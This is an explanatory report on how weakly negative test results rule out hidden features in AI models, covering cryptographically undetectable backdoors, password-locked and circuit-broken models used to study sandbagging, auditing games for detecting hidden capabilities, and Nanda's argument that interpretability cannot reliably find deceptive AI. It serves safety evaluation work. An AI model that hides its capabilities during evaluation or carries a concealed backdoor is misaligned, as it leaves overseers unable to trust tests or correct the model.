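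A second mechanism can also take over when the usual one fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters recalls facts. They disabled an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on unrelated prompts, which should have lowered the score of the model's answer. In one example, after they disabled layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. For disabled layers in the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found such compensation across the whole range of text used for pretraining, though it was imperfect and noisy.

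Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this is not a backup switching on. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and varied the strength λ of the main signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the opposite signal). The contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

With invented values of 1 for "own" and −3 for γ, the component contributes −2 in the normal model, so it works against the verdict. When a researcher removes the main signal, the component contributes 1. It seems to have started compensating, but γ has not changed. Of the 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. If compensation usually works this way, testers can look for it in the intact model before they delete anything.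 The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, so the pattern may not hold for longer outputs.

A circuit can also stay inactive until a particular input triggers it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could add a circuit that approves any application whose least important digits fit a secret pattern. As with a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase, random test cases would almost never trigger it.

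Finally, a model can rebuild a skill from general knowledge or from its prompt. It might, for example, work out a security exploit from basic programming concepts. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that knows no French but could translate single French words if its prompt included a French–English dictionary. They would not count this as a capability of the model, because they require a "reasonable" prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability, such as one that asks the model to imitate a professional translator. A developer worried about misuse may need a broader definition, since users can supply documents and tools. Even under the narrower definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

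### What a negative result does to the odds

How much a negative result should change a tester's mind depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the feature is present. Let s be the test's sensitivity, and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that it reports a feature that is absent. By Bayes' theorem,

P(present | negative result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

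With even odds beforehand, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%. The table gives the results for three sensitivities at the same false-alarm rate.

| Sensitivity | Negative result, 50% before | Negative result, 90% before | Positive result, 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 49% | 95% |
| 60% | 30% | 79% | 92% |
| 8% | 49% | 90% | 62% |

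A sensitivity of 8% is realistic for some searches. When Korznikov and colleagues built activations from known features, three of their four SAEs each recovered between 7% and 9% of those features. A positive result from such an insensitive test can still be useful, since it raises the probability that the feature is present from 50% to 62%. With a lower false-alarm rate of 1%, a positive result would raise the probability to 89%, but a negative result would still only lower it to 48%.

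The starting probability matters as much as the test's sensitivity. Fine-tuning brought back much of the knowledge after most of the unlearning methods that researchers have tested on language models. A developer who uses a similar method should therefore start with a probability well above 50% that the model still has the capability. If the starting probability is 90%, a negative result from even the most sensitive test in the table only lowers it to close to 50%.

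The formula applies only to the feature, and a model may have the capability without it. Suppose a negative result leaves a 10% chance that the feature remains, and a model without the feature has a 20% chance of being able to do the task another way. If the feature is always enough for the task, the chance that the model still has the capability is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28%. If a perfect search found nothing, the chance would still be 20%.

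### Tests that share a blind spot

Running more tests helps only if they don't all miss the same features. If each test detects a feature that is present 60% of the time, and the tests miss independently, then two tests will both miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and five will all miss it about 1% of the time.

Now suppose 30% of features cannot be detected by any test of this kind, perhaps because the test data never activates them. Each test detects six in seven of the remaining features, so its overall sensitivity is still 60%. Running more tests cannot reduce the share of missed features below 30%. The table gives the probability that a feature remains when every test is negative, assuming even odds beforehand and a false-alarm rate of 5% for the whole set of tests.

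| Number of tests | Independent misses | 30% invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 14% | 25% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 24% |

In the last column, ten tests provide no more evidence than a single test with a sensitivity of 70%. Assuming that the tests were independent would give a probability about two thousand times too low. Training ten probes on the same activations with the same labels is likely to be close to this case, because wrong labels or an inactive feature would make all ten fail together.

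### Measuring sensitivity with planted features

Measuring a test's sensitivity requires positive controls, which are models known to contain the feature. A developer could make them by planting several new facts or triggers in copies of a model through training, then hiding these with the same kind of training used for the real removal. The developer would then give the copies to a tester who doesn't know what each one contains. The developer also needs copies with nothing planted, to measure false alarms.

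Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Suppose the tester finds all 20 of 20 planted features. If the test's true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)²⁰. It falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14,

so with 95% confidence the miss rate could still be as high as 14%. At even odds and a 5% false-alarm rate, a later negative result would then leave a probability of about 13% that the feature remains. If the tester had missed one of the 20, the upper limit would be 22%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 finds out of 59, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299 out of 299.

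These limits apply only to features like the planted ones. A fact taught by a short fine-tuning run may be much easier or harder to find than knowledge from pretraining, as Deeb and Roger found with their invented birth years. A tester can plant features that vary in strength, frequency and length of training, and report the sensitivity for each kind, but can't plant a kind of encoding that nobody has thought of. If sensitivity falls steadily as features become rarer, the test probably does even worse on features rarer than any planted.

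### Password-locked models as positive controls

Greenblatt and colleagues created positive controls for whole capabilities. They trained language models to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one when it didn't. In the coding task, for example, a capable model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate a poor one with 1 billion. Testers without the password see only the weak performance, but the researchers can use the password to check that the capability is there, which isn't possible with unlearned models.

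Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Fine-tuning on a subject where the model's ability was never hidden did not work well, so the tester has to know roughly which capability to look for.

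Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of demonstrating them, was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics. The locked model was imitating a weaker model that was very bad at mathematics, so it produced few correct solutions to reward. A tester who used only this method could have concluded that the locked model was poor at mathematics, even though entering the password would have revealed that it was not.

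*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test using password-locked models. Sandbagging means concealing one's true abilities during an evaluation. A red team prepared five models. Two were locked to hide their abilities, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the locked models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes. It correctly flagged one locked model, but it also flagged all three harmless models and cleared the other locked one.

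When the blue team could also fine-tune the models, it classified two of the five correctly. A single correct example restored the full performance of both locked models, but the harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement after fine-tuning does not prove that a model had a hidden capability. By the same calculation as before, finding both locked models is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

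A test's sensitivity can also depend heavily on how a capability was hidden. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares several recovery methods on password-locked Mistral models and on circuit-broken versions, in which further training had changed the internal activations as well as the answers when the password was absent. The table gives the accuracy after each method on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

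| Recovery method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
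| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The last method looks for attention heads whose activity becomes less connected to that of related heads when the model hides its ability. It then trains small adjustments to only those heads.

Solved examples in the prompt revealed the ability of the locked base model but not of the circuit-broken one, and fine-tuning did the reverse. A tester who had measured either method's sensitivity on only one kind of model would have badly misjudged its sensitivity on the other. The noise method failed on all four models, although in the same study it roughly doubled the accuracy of a Qwen model prompted to hide its ability.

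Capabilities that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models to perform well with the password, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to bring back. In a small experiment, models that learned the password rule from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it in later fine-tuning. The sensitivities measured on ordinary locked models are therefore probably too optimistic for capabilities hidden since pretraining.

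### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Positive controls can't rule out a feature designed to defeat every practical test. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such designs exist, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their backdoors let whoever holds a secret key get the output they want by slightly changing any input. Their two kinds of construction hide the backdoor from different kinds of testers.

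The simpler kind of backdoor works on any classifier. It adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input. Only someone with the key can produce this code. Testers who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

The stronger kind hides the backdoor even from testers who can read all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Detecting the backdoor would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof covers only two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer.

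For such a backdoor, any efficient test is about as likely to give a positive result on a clean network as on a backdoored one. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then has a sensitivity of about 5%, and the formula gives

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5.

If no efficient test can detect a feature, a negative result from such a test does not change the odds that the network still has it. Combining several efficient tests does not help, because the combination is itself an efficient test and will also miss the feature.

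*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to some networks with many layers. The first layer must compress the input with fixed random weights, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The trainer chooses the first layer together with a secret list of numbers z, so that adding z to any input barely changes the output, even though z can be large.

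With enough compression, the weights have almost the same distribution as those of an honestly trained network, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which kind they had. Finding a pair of inputs with nearly the same output wouldn't show that the network has a backdoor, because honest networks of this type contain such pairs too. The trainer knows where these pairs are, but nobody else can find them efficiently if the cryptographic assumptions hold. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

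These proofs rule out a general guarantee that some efficient test will find every planted behaviour in every network. They do not show that ordinary training or unlearning produces undetectable features. They require a malicious trainer, and the proofs that hold against testers who have the weights cover only restricted types of network. Developers who train their own models and control the random numbers are much less exposed than customers who buy a finished model.

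Developers can get some protection without detecting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking that the trainer followed the procedure with properly generated random numbers, or adding noise to inputs when the model runs. Noise works only if the developer knows roughly how much a trigger can change an input. A little more training does not reliably remove backdoors, because they proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

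### Nanda's argument about proving a negative

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that examining a very advanced model's internals is unlikely to make researchers highly confident that it is not deceptive. He had earlier believed that it could. One of his reasons applies to any search for a feature. Researchers can find evidence for or against a hypothesis, but to prove that a model has no circuits for deception, they would have to rule out everything they might have overlooked. He asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?", and wonders whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

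The study by Ahmad and colleagues shows why such percentages are not very reassuring. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron accounted for 53% of the effect that separated true from false statements. The model has about 459,000 neurons of this type, so an explanation that covered 99.9% of them could still leave out about 459, possibly including that one.

Nanda's other reasons include superposition, the errors of tools such as SAEs, and the lack of a correct description of a large model to check results against. Models also seem to contain many small, untidy rules alongside their clearer structure, and a capable model might learn to organise its computations in ways that the usual tools can't read. He is more hopeful about showing that a model is deceptive than about showing that it is not, which is consistent with the calculation for insensitive tests. His forecast is about current methods,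 and he makes an exception for breakthroughs that AI systems might make if they do the research.

One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. This is a good answer in principle, because nobody would then have to prove that the rest was harmless. But another reader objected that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models that they cover. Bushnaq estimates that running a model on SAE reconstructions also makes it much less capable. The reconstructions may carry information that nobody has noticed, so a part that researchers believe they understand could still contain the feature.

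### When imperfect tests add up

Nanda still recommends using these tests, as part of a combination of many imperfect methods. He argues that even an unreliable method helps if its errors are not correlated with the errors of the others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

The calculation with independent misses supports this position, since five tests with a sensitivity of only 60% reduced an even chance to 1%. But the misses have to be independent among cases where the feature is present, which is most plausible when the tests would fail for unrelated reasons. For example, a linear probe may miss a feature because the network encodes it nonlinearly, and a fine-tuning test may miss it because of a poor learning rate. Neither cause makes the other more likely, so the two negative results together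 are much better evidence than either alone.

Tests are not independent when one cause can make several of them fail. If a backdoor responds to a rare phrase that is not in the test data, probes, SAEs and ordinary behavioural tests can all miss it. They would also all fail if the developer used the same wrong definition of the feature in each. If training rewarded the network for defeating one probe, similar probes are likely to fail too. An adversary who knows which tests a developer uses can design a feature to avoid them all.

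On the two base Mistral models, prompting with solved examples and fine-tuning failed in different cases, so a tester who used both would have found the hidden ability each time. On the circuit-broken Mistral instruct model, four of the five methods scored below 30% and the best reached only 39%. Circuit breaking had either blocked all five methods or damaged the ability itself.

A tester can check whether two tests err independently by running both on the same planted features and counting how many both miss. Suppose each test misses 40 of 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss about 16, and two negative results lower an even chance that the feature is present to 14%. If both miss 35, two negative results lower it only to 27%, slightly below the 30% after one test.
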